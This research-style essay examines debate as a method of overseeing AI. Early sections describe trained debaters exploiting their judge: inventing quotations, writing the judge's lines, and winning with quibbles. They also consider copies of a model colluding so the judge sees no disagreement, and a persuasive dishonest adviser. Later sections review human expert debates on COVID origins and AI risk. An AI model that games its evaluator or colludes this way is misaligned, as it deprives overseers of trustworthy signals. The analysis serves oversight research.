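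Win rates can also reveal that one side has become too strong. If a proponent usually solves about 70% of similar problems and the judge starts rejecting 95% of its solutions, the skeptic is almost certainly getting correct solutions rejected. A steady win rate means little, since both sides may be getting better at exploiting the judge at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues had proponents and skeptics from different stages of training play each other. The skeptic clearly improved for roughly the first quarter of training, and the proponent until about 40% of the way through. Such matches show whether the players are still changing, but not whether they are becoming more honest.

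Anyone who read the transcripts could see much of the misbehaviour in these experiments. Proponents wrote the judge's lines, skeptics used capitals and invented quotations, and the judge's replies got shorter. A program can count most of these things and check quotations against the solution, but no single feature is likely to be conclusive. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that the judge made more mistakes when "All tests passed!" was printed, but the correlation was only −0.035. Shorter replies are ambiguous too, because the weakened judge's replies shrank in every format, including the one that worked best.

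A developer can do some of the checking before training starts. Following Lyu and colleagues, the developer can give the judge worthless answers, such as a lone brace, and count how many it approves. This takes no answer key, because a brace is never the right answer. The developer can then count how often the model produces such answers on its own. In six runs with only two planted tricks each, this method correctly predicted which trick would take hold first and roughly when.

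The equivalent test for a skeptic is an invented objection to a correct solution, which requires some problems with known answers. A developer could mix a few of these problems into training and measure how often the judge accepts the invented objection. Judge hacking seems to carry over easily from one question to another, so a small set might be enough if the problems closely resemble the open questions.

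## What a concession should count for

A concession is a debater's admission that the other side is right about a point or the whole claim. An honest concession means the judge no longer has to settle that point. But debaters trained to win have a reason never to concede, and models in friendlier discussions often give up correct answers. The judge therefore has to consider why a debater conceded before deciding how much the concession should count.

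### Kinds of concession

The invented claim about monitor M can illustrate the main kinds of concession. M reads 500 transcripts, 100 of which contain sabotage. The proponent claims that M flags at least 90 of those 100 and at most 4 of the other 400.

Suppose the skeptic lists eleven sabotage transcripts that M missed. The proponent reruns M on them, gets the same result and withdraws the claim. This is a full concession, and the judge can rule for the skeptic after a quick look at the list. A full concession by the skeptic is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the skeptic looked for a flaw and found none. Its value depends on how thorough the search was. If the argument is long and the error well hidden, even an honest skeptic may accept a false claim.

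The proponent might instead concede a side point, for example that M flagged three harmless transcripts. The claim allows four, so it still stands. The judge should treat the three false alarms as settled and keep count of them, because the skeptic now needs to find only two more to refute the claim.

A debater can also concede something to look fair. For example, the proponent volunteers that M is slow and expensive, which is irrelevant to the claim, and then asks the judge to trust its word that the agent knew about the monitor. The judge should infer nothing about what the agent knew from this concession. The smaller judge in the experiment with imaginary countries often trusted a speaker for a similar reason. Judges can't see a debater's motives, but they can ask whether the concession weakened its case.

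Capitulation means giving up a position under social pressure, without a good reason. Suppose the skeptic has found eleven misses, the proponent replies that several reviewers counted only ten, and the skeptic apologises and accepts ten without recounting. The reply contained no evidence about any particular transcript, so the judge should treat the objection as still open and look at the eleventh transcript.

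Some rules also treat silence as a concession. Competitive debaters call unanswered arguments "dropped", and Prasad and Nguyen included dropped arguments in the judging criteria for their debates between models. The rule is reasonable when a debater had room to answer. But suppose the skeptic uses 100 words to raise ten short objections, and the proponent needs 40 words to rebut each one. A 100-word reply can rebut only two, so the skeptic wins the other eight under this rule, however weak they are. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by telling their skeptic to make only one decisive point. Where the rules allow more, the judge could ask about the most important unanswered objection and hold silence against the debater only if they still don't answer.

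### Paying a skeptic to concede

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A skeptic scores 1 if the judge rules for it and 0 otherwise. Because the judge makes mistakes, the skeptic's attacks succeed 80% of the time when the claim has a flaw and 20% of the time when the claim is correct. If conceding scores 0, the skeptic never concedes, because attacking has an expected score of 0.2 even when the skeptic is certain that the claim is correct.

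Now suppose that conceding pays 0.35. If the skeptic thinks the claim is right with probability p, attacking is worth

0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

This is less than 0.35 when p is above 0.75, so the skeptic concedes only when it is more than 75% sure that the claim is right. If the skeptic's confidence is accurate, this payment also lets the judge take a concession to mean that the claim is more than 75% likely to be right.

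The right score for a concession depends on how easily the skeptic can fool the judge, so a score that works at the start of training can stop working later. If attacks on correct claims succeeded only 5% of the time, a score of about 0.24 would produce the same 75% threshold. If the skeptic learned during training to win 40% of those attacks, it would attack rather than concede for 0.35, even when certain that the claim was right.

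Raising the payment makes concessions more common but less informative:

| Payment for conceding | How sure the skeptic must be that the claim is right |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | It never gains by conceding |
| 0.35 | More than 75% |
| 0.5 | More than 50% |
| 0.65 | More than 25% |
| More than 0.8 | It always concedes |

If a concession scores 0.65, a skeptic that is 70% sure the claim is flawed will concede without mentioning the flaw, because it expects to score only 0.62 by attacking the claim.

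Rewarding the skeptic for conceding also makes collusion possible. If the proponent still receives 1 when the skeptic concedes, the two sides receive a total of 1.35, compared with 1 when they argue. Two copies of a model that alternate roles would average 0.675 each by always conceding and 0.5 by always arguing, whether or not the claims are true. Ordinary training does not lead directly to collusion, because it scores each speech by its own reward, and a skeptic with a good objection scores higher by using it. But copies of one model might learn to coordinate, and the judge would then see no disagreement between them.

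Taking the reward for conceding out of the proponent's share, so that the proponent gets 0.65, removes the joint gain, but it also means that a concession gives the proponent the same reward whether its claim is correct or flawed. A proponent with a flawed claim gets 0.65 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from an attack, while one with a correct claim gets 0.65 instead of an expected 0.8.

### Skeptics that stopped conceding

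The skeptics that Kenton and colleagues trained on competition mathematics conceded often early in training and rarely later. Under the default prompt, the skeptic's primary duty was to the truth, and misleading the judge was a direct failure of its role. If the solution was correct, the skeptic had to say that it had found no material flaws. Under an alternative prompt, a skeptic that could find no mistake was not to suggest that the solution was correct, since it might have missed something, but to point the judge to the part most worth checking.

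Both prompts led to the same behaviour because the constant-sum reward outweighed them. A quibble that swayed just one of the judge's eight votes earned the skeptic a reward of 0.125, while confirming the solution earned it close to nothing. The skeptic could probably have recognised correct solutions, since the same model learned to do so when rewarded for it.

Allowing draws, a seemingly obvious way to reduce the penalty for backing down, did not help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. Those runs suggest that letting the skeptic back down without losing is not enough by itself, though a well-chosen reward for conceding might still help.

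### Rewarding agreement

Under the training reward that Elasky and colleagues propose, debaters who agree get nothing if they are right and both lose if they are wrong. The proposal does not fix the amounts, so this example assumes that winning a disagreement is worth 1, losing one −1 and a shared mistake −1. With the success rates from the earlier example, the skeptic expects 0.6 − 1.2p from attacking and −d(1 − p) from agreeing, where d is the probability that the judge catches a shared mistake. The skeptic therefore agrees when p is above (0.6 + d)/(1.2 + d). If the judge catches every shared mistake, this threshold is 73%, almost the same as with the payment of 0.35. It falls to 54% if the judge catches one in ten and to 50% if the judge catches none.

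A trainer could keep d high by mixing in problems with known answers, as long as the debaters can't tell which ones they are.

The rule also gives proponents an incentive to provoke objections they can defeat, because the expected reward for a correct solution is 0.6 if the skeptic attacks and 0 if it agrees. Training might therefore teach proponents to make correct solutions look slightly doubtful. A small reward for the proponent when both sides agree would reduce this incentive, but it would also make collusion possible again.

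Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) also proposes payoffs that are not zero-sum, as part of a case for debate that does not rely on breaking every question into small pieces. Both proposals give up the constant-sum reward, which penalizes honest concessions but is also the main protection against debaters who work together against the judge.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the skeptic decided before the speeches began whether to agree with the solution, and could not switch sides afterwards. The experiments therefore show how skeptics judge a solution on first reading, but not whether they would concede after a good rebuttal.

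### Models that give up correct answers

Three studies report the opposite failure, in which models abandon correct answers. The studies mostly tested group discussions that end in a vote, not judged debates.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested various groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model revised its answer twice before the group voted. The tests covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, with 100 questions each and five repetitions. Discussion lowered the group's accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense, although many of the changes were small. In the worst case, a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on general knowledge.

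Wynn and colleagues found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That count can mislead when a model starts out mostly right, because it has few wrong answers to correct. For example, if a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100, changes 5% of those to wrong ones and corrects 40% of its wrong answers, it loses about as many right answers as it gains.

Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member of the group shared it. This can be reasonable. If three equally good models are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, a model that disagrees with the other two has only a 25% chance of being right. But a lone dissenter joining the majority doesn't change the result of the vote, so the drops in group accuracy must come mostly from groups in which members of a correct majority changed their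 minds, or in which there was no majority to begin with.

The prompt may have encouraged this, since it described the other models' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer. Wynn and colleagues also told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of what a real reward would do in training.

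In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of reading other models' arguments from the effect of being asked to try again. They ran groups of ten copies of one small model for three rounds. In one condition, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine. In another, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others'. The questions were hard arithmetic problems and university-level questions in subjects such as physics and logic. Qwen answered 1,017 of the arithmetic problems, and the other tests used 100 questions each.

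| Test and model | Right answers abandoned in discussion | Wrong answers corrected in discussion | Group accuracy, discussion | Group accuracy, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| University, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
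| University, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| University, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Discussion did worse than solitary revision in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. A third condition suggests another cause for Ministral's 70%, which looks like an extreme case of capitulation. When the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, Ministral's accuracy on arithmetic was 31.3%, so more than half of the drop from 48.3% to 20.7% appeared without any peer pressure. Long, distracting text seems to have confused the model, and a judge who saw it change its answer could easily have mistaken the confusion for a concession.

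Larger models also fail to settle on the right answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. For questions on which the models disagreed and at least one was right, it reports how often the group failed to agree unanimously on the right answer. The failure rate reached 86.36% for two copies of Llama on common-sense questions and was 49.35% for three copies. These figures overstate capitulation because they also include disagreements that continue to the end, such as when one model keeps defending the right answer and its opponent never accepts it.

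The same study varied how agreeable the models were, using eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who puts harmony first. Groups did worst when every member was highly agreeable and best when they mixed troublemakers and peacemakers. Changing the agreeableness of a separate judge made little difference.

### Debaters who expect to win

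Models behave quite differently in debates they are supposed to win. In the policy debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran, the models' average confidence that they would win rose even as they heard the opposing case. A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. The average estimate still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the estimate started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. People are overconfident too. In an earlier study of college debaters that Prasad and Nguyen cite, the average estimate was 65%, but individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

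Overconfidence is a problem for any scheme that rewards concessions. A reward of 0.35 appeals only to a debater who thinks its chance of winning is below 35%. Even models that knew their odds were 50% ended the debate with estimates that were, on average, well above 35%. But they were debating policy motions, which have no correct answer, and estimating their chance of winning rather than of being right. Debaters might be more realistic about a technical claim with a visible error.

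The two groups of findings are easier to reconcile if the models were mostly following their prompts. The discussion prompts invited them to revise their answers, and they often did so without good reason. The debate prompts gave them a side to defend, and they became more confident in it whatever the other side said. Whether a model concedes may therefore depend more on its instructions than on the merits of the claim.

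### How much a concession proves

Bayes' rule shows what a judge can learn when a debater gives way:

P(wrong | yields) = P(yields | wrong) P(wrong) / [P(yields | wrong) P(wrong) + P(yields | right) P(right)]

If both sides looked equally likely to be right beforehand, the strength of a concession as evidence depends only on how many times more often the debater concedes when wrong than when right. If a debater concedes 40% of the time when wrong and 2% of the time when right, then after a concession there is a 95% chance that it was wrong. The chance is the same if the rates are 4% and 0.2%, so even rare concessions can be very informative. A concession proves almost nothing if the debater concedes almost as often when right as when wrong.

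Real models can come very close to that. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. At each turn, an adviser could keep its answer or adopt the other's. These yielding rates follow from the paper's figures for how often each adviser made each kind of move. The last column assumes that each side had a 50% chance of being right beforehand.

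| Adviser | Yields when right | Yields when wrong | Chance that it was wrong, given that it yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 86.6% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.2% | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59.4% | 69.1% | 53.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 26.8% | 47.6% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o conceded so readily that a judge would learn nothing from its concessions. Of the four models, Kimi K2 Thinking made the most informative concessions, but a judge who relied on them would still be wrong about a third of the time.

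The advisers' confidence ratings (high, medium or low) would not have helped much. The published error scores imply that GLM-4.6's rating was "high" nearly every time it switched, whether to the right answer or the wrong one.

A judge could measure a debater's yielding rates on questions with known answers and weigh its concessions accordingly. The rates would have to come from the same format and a similar stage of training, because Kenton and colleagues' skeptics changed so much between the start and end of training. It is simpler to require a conceding debater to give a reason that the judge can check. If the proponent in the cubic dispute had admitted that the cubic has only one real root at E = 3.62, the judge could have confirmed this without needing to know how often the proponent gives in.

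### Resolving the disagreement together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* makes concessions the main part of the procedure. At each turn, both advisers identify the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. They then reconsider how confident they are, and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

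The experiment used 620 questions from three sets of expert-level problems and two pairs of advisers, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The reported average gain over debate is 12.9%, which means percentage points:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
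| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger adviser | 64.6% |

Joint resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Most of the gain came from one pair of advisers, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, with an average lead over debate of 21.3 points. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the average lead was 4.3 points, and two independent advisers did better than joint resolution, at 59.3% against 56.5%.

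The comparison with the stronger adviser is a little unfair, because a judge may not know which adviser is stronger. A second experiment dealt with this by removing questions until each adviser was right about half the time, so a judge who always believed the same adviser would score about 50%. Joint resolution averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%, so the discussion moved the advisers towards the truth overall. But on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judge to the right answer only about 35% of the time. Evidently, the adviser who was wrong persuaded the one who was right more often than the reverse.

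With GPT-4o mini as judge, the advisers reached agreement on 607 of 619 completed questions. The judge could read their original disagreement in the transcript, but it adopted their agreed answer on 605 of those 607, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. One adviser had started with the right answer on every question, so whenever the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, one of them had given up the right one. This happened on more than a third of the questions.

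The paper's proof in favour of joint resolution requires the advisers' confidence to be accurate. It guarantees that both advisers end on the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap between an adviser's confidence and the outcome. The experiment recorded "high" confidence as 75%, so even an adviser that was always highly confident and always right would have a β of 0.0625, which lowers the guarantee to 50%. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect the method to work with these advisers, and the case for it depends on the measured results.

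With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, joint resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate when the judge was the weakest available, but about 3 points lower with the stronger judges. A judge who can follow an argument seems to benefit from hearing the disagreement itself.

The experiment assumed that both advisers were honest. The paper argues that a dishonest adviser would harm debate and joint resolution about equally, but joint resolution seems more vulnerable. In a debate, an honest opponent has to keep objecting to the end, so the judge at least hears the objection. In joint resolution, a persuasive liar only has to win over the other adviser, and GPT-4o gave up the right answer at 86% of its opportunities even when nobody was trying to deceive it. One possible safeguard would be to have a skeptic who took no part in the discussion attack every agreed answer.

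## Judged debates between human experts

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested that scientists who disagree about a technical question of public importance should argue it before a panel of other scientists. His idea, which became known as the science court, came half a century before anyone proposed training AI systems through debate. It never got the major public test he wanted, but experts have since debated before paid judges, before a voting audience and with no judge.

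### The science court

Politicians often have to act on evidence they cannot evaluate, and the experts who explain it to them may be campaigning for a particular policy. Kantrowitz wanted a hearing that dealt only with the facts. Garfield's *Contemplating a Science Court* gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. A science court could rule on whether such a system was technically feasible, but it would leave others to decide the political and moral question of whether the country ought to build it.

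*The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1993) reprints a presidential task force's 1976 plan for a science court. Each side would have an advocate, and the judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had not taken a side. The advocates would write out their factual claims, and each would accept or challenge the other's. Accepted claims would stand. The advocates would cross-examine each other on the rest, and the judges would then say which claims they believed. The OpenAI trials of 2019 narrowed disputes in much the same way, by making debaters accept or challenge each objection.

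The outcome would be an account of what is and is not known about the question. The judges would not recommend a policy. Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, a law review article that defends Kantrowitz's model, explains that their findings would hold only until new evidence appeared.

Critics doubted that a court could separate facts from values. Suppose that 9 of 50 rats fed a food additive develop tumours, compared with 4 of 50 on a normal diet (invented figures). Both sides could accept those numbers and still disagree about whether the study "shows a cancer risk", because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance and people differ in how much evidence they require. Someone who mainly fears missing a carcinogen will require less evidence than someone who mainly fears a needless ban. A judge who decides whether the study shows a risk is therefore making a choice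 about values, even if the ruling discusses only the data.

Choosing the question is political too. A hearing on whether a missile shield would work leaves out the objection that building one would start an arms race. Critics also worried that the public would treat a provisional ruling as final, and that scientists in the minority would find it harder to be heard afterwards.

These objections are strong against broad verdicts but much weaker against narrow ones. A court that reported only the tumour counts and the probability of getting them by chance would have avoided most of the trouble, though it would have told politicians less than they wanted to know. Martin considered the dangers at length but ended by asking whether the court would be worth it, and that question was never answered. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, written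 26 years after he first proposed the idea, Kantrowitz (1993) looks back on his efforts to get a major public test.

### A $100,000 bet on the origin of COVID-19

A private bet came closer to a science court than any government did. The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, which tries to settle disputed questions by calculation. Its analysts estimate the odds of a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. For each piece of evidence, they then multiply the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on the results. When the truth is unlikely to come out by itself, the two sides debate before judges they have agreed on.

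Rootclaim had concluded that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, thought it had passed to people from an animal at the city's Huanan seafood market. He took the bet, staking a large part of his savings. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* gives a long account of what followed. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, held both sides' money and received $1,000 for doing so.

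The two sides advertised for judges on a forum for Alexander's readers and agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, 15 on the debate itself and the rest on checking claims and writing decisions. The three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the genetics session. The judges could question the debaters and declare a draw, and they ruled separately.

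Miller's main evidence was the link between early cases and the market. The first five confirmed patients were vendors there, and about half of the next 40 had some connection to it. Positive samples clustered in the corner where vendors sold wild animals, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. About one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear there at one in 10,000.

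Wilf replied that seafood markets are simply places where outbreaks become visible. When China had almost no COVID-19, several new clusters began in such markets, including a large one in Beijing, and nobody thought those came from live animals. Miller answered that contaminated goods, such as imported frozen fish in the Beijing case, had started those outbreaks.

The best evidence for a leak was the outbreak's location and a feature of the virus. Wuhan has Asia's biggest coronavirus laboratory, and SARS-CoV-2 has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch that helps it infect human airways. None of its known close relatives has this site. Two years before the pandemic, the laboratory and its American partners had applied for money to add such sites to bat viruses. Miller pointed out that they did not get the money, that the application gave this part of the work to the Americans, and that the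 laboratory had no known virus close enough to build from. He also argued that the site was an odd design that no engineer would have expected to work well.

Both judges ruled for Miller and included a calculation with their decisions, though neither trusted it much. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning before presenting his calculation, and said he was not convinced that the method suited the question. Van Treuren also judged the case by intuition, and was relieved when the two answers matched. He thought such calculations make reasoning easier to read but no more objective, because judges use intuition to choose the figures.

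Alexander put everyone's figures into one table, grouped here into five rows. A figure above 1 favours a leak, and a figure below 1 favours an animal origin. Multiplying the figures in a column gives its final odds.

| | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, if the institute was working on such a virus | 80 | 128 | 165 |
| First known cases at the market | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
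| Features of the virus | 50 | 40 | 4.25 |
| Whether the institute had, and could have made, such a virus | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Final odds of a leak | 533 to 1 for | 1,300 to 1 against | 285 to 1 against |

Wilf and Stansifer disagreed mostly about the market, which Stansifer counted as a thousand times stronger evidence than Wilf did. Stansifer also thought it less likely that the institute was doing this kind of research and could have made the virus. They hardly differed on the starting odds or on the virus itself. The calculations were probably most useful for showing where the two disagreed, which few written arguments would have shown so clearly.

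### What the losing side objected to

Wilf respected the judges but thought they had made mathematical mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* quotes a reply in which he argued that the whole case for an animal origin depends on the market. Without it, he said, a leak becomes the leading explanation, and Alexander's own estimate would switch to 94% for a leak.

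The arithmetic is right for Alexander's figures but works less well for the judges'. Replacing their market figures with Wilf's 0.5 gives odds of about 0.8 to 1 from Stansifer and 1.8 to 1 from van Treuren, so one would lean slightly towards an animal and the other slightly towards a leak. The market evidence did decide the case, but without it the judges would have been close to undecided, because they also doubted that the institute could have made the virus.

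Wilf also objected to figures as extreme as one in 10,000. A DNA laboratory may report that only one innocent person in a billion would match a sample, but mix-ups and planted evidence are far more common than that, so the real chance of a false match is much higher. The same reasoning applies to the market. If there is a 1% chance that Miller's argument overlooks something that would make a market cluster 50% likely after a leak, the overall chance of a cluster is about one in 200 rather than one in 10,000, and the evidence is 50 times weaker.

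Alexander accepted this but warned against taking it too far. Someone who lists 100 ways the sun might fail to rise, and is 99% sure of ruling out each, ends up with a 37% chance of a sunrise. There is no formula for how much to allow for error. After exchanging emails with Wilf, Alexander cut the weight he gave the market from 10,000 to 500, partly because Wilf was so sure of his position.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, also complains that Rootclaim deliberately gave cautious figures while Miller gave extreme ones, and that judges who could not decide between the two sides ended up somewhere in the middle, which favoured Miller. This incentive to exaggerate would be a serious flaw in any debate scored by probabilities. If one side claims 10,000 to 1 on its best point, the other claims 20 to 1 on its own, and the judge discounts each claim to its square root,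 the results are 100 to 1 and about 4.5 to 1, so the side that exaggerated wins by a factor of about 22.

The judges' figures only partly fit this explanation. On the market, their figures were close to Miller's 0.00025 and far from the middle, so he seems to have convinced them. On the insertion that created the furin cleavage site, they gave 20 and 25. Wilf's figure was 20, though he later said he could have argued for a million to one. The judges do seem to have taken his cautious figure at face value.

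Miller's most extreme number, odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak, was partly a joke. He got it by multiplying some twenty doubtful steps, after Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a leak. Multiplying like this also treats related facts as independent, but a scientist who makes one unusual choice in designing a virus may well make another for the same reason. Alexander at first presented the figure as Miller's estimate and later apologised to him.

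Finally, Wilf thought that Miller's skill had overshadowed the evidence. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. For another debate, Wilf would want written arguments instead of video, and regular reports from the judges on their thinking.

Debating in writing would remove the advantage of a quick memory and give both sides time to check things. The reports are riskier because they would let a debater correct a judge's misunderstanding early, but also learn what works on these two judges in particular. Trained models learn to exploit their judges in the same way. Alexander was sympathetic to both changes but doubted that either would have altered the result.

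### Who gave way, and what the verdict settled

Miller made the only clear admission of error in the debate. He had said that growing the virus in a certain kind of laboratory mouse would produce a particular mutation, then noticed that he had confused two kinds of mouse and said so. The point was minor, and the judges still ruled for him. Astral Codex Ten reports that one critic later opened 20 to 30 online comments with the mistake, as though it discredited everything else. This helps show why experts who argue in public, with reputations to lose, so rarely concede anything.

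Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its estimate of the probability of a leak. Wilf asked the judges to correct what he saw as errors in their written decisions, which delayed the announcement. He also offered Miller a rematch, which Miller declined.

The verdict settled who got the money and also moved some onlookers. Alexander's estimate of the probability of an animal origin rose from about 50% to 90%. On Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions, users first gave Wilf's side a 70% chance of winning the debate, then swung towards Miller as the videos appeared. But their estimate of the probability that a leak had happened fell only from about 70% to 60%. Many of those bettors probably never watched the videos, and others may have thought Miller was the better debater but still wrong.

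The verdict also rests on only two judges. Before the debate, Miller guessed that a fair-minded person would side with him 80% of the time, so two independent judges would both go against him only 4% of the time. But van Treuren and Stansifer watched the same speeches, and anything misleading in them could have misled both. Better support for the verdict comes from a group of practised forecasters who studied the question at about the same time. They put the chance of an animal origin at 75%, although they used the debate as one of their sources.

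The wider dispute continued. *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) quotes a World Health Organization report that calls work on the origins "unfinished", and mentions new analyses by a physicist and an economist that favour a lab leak. In August 2026, Zeteo hosted a debate on the question between the virologist Angela Rasmussen and Ashish Jha, who had coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response.

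This kind of debate is hard to repeat on other subjects. Judges must know enough to follow the evidence but still be undecided, and on many questions few such people exist. Alexander's example is a debate about whether the Earth is flat, where anyone still undecided would be too strange to trust. Wilf had also agreed to debate vaccines with the businessman Steve Kirsch, but after a year of trying they could not agree on judges.

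### AI risk before an audience

On 22 June 2023, four well-known AI researchers debated in Toronto before a paying audience. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. The audience judged the debate by voting twice, and the side that gained more support between the votes won.

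*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate and 33% did not. Munk Debates reports that 3% changed their opinion, while Global Nerdy reports a 4% gain for the side against the motion. That gain won the debate for LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, although nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

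We can learn little even about this audience from a net change of 3 or 4 points. It could mean that 3% switched and everyone else stayed put, or that 13% went one way and 10% the other. The motion was also vague. It gave no date or probability, so two listeners who both put the risk of extinction at 1% could reasonably have voted on opposite sides and cancelled each other out.

### Twenty-two forecasters and no judge

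In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters gave very different estimates of the main threats to humanity. According to its full report, the institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out where they differ, to try to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk.

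The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two groups. The "concerned" group consisted of experts in the field, and the "skeptical" group mainly of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Nobody ruled on who was right, and the measure of success was whether the estimates moved closer together and whether the groups could name the evidence that would change their estimates.

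The estimates hardly moved. The concerned group's median was 20% and the skeptical group's 0.12%, and neither group shifted substantially towards the other.

The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptical group gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group would worry somewhat less if years went by without one. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

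An example shows how a question that matters to both sides can do little to settle their disagreement. The estimates of 20% and 0.12% are real, but the rest are invented.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk estimate if it comes | Risk estimate if it doesn't | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 60% | 22% | 17% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 20% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

The finding would more than triple the skeptical group's estimate but leave it below 1%. It would also raise the concerned group's estimate, so the gap would grow from 19.9 points to 21.6. If the finding never came, the gap would shrink to about 17. An onlooker who thinks the finding has a 40% chance of appearing therefore expects a gap of 18.8 points, about one point less than today. If both groups thought the finding equally likely, and the onlooker agreed with them, the expected gap would not shrink.

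The wording of the cruxes also caused trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on a discussion forum, and one reader could not tell how hard this kind of self-copying had to be. It might only require some copies of a system to restart others that someone has switched off, or it might require breaking into secure computing centres, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. The answer could be yes under the easy reading and no under the hard one, so the two sides might disagree about whether the crux had come true.

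The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. When asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in the next thousand years, the skeptical group gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the more surprising results. The figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100, because the question covers more kinds of harm as well as more time. Still, people who give 0.12% for 2100 and 30% for the next thousand years evidently do not think AI is harmless. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon things could go wrong, and how badly.

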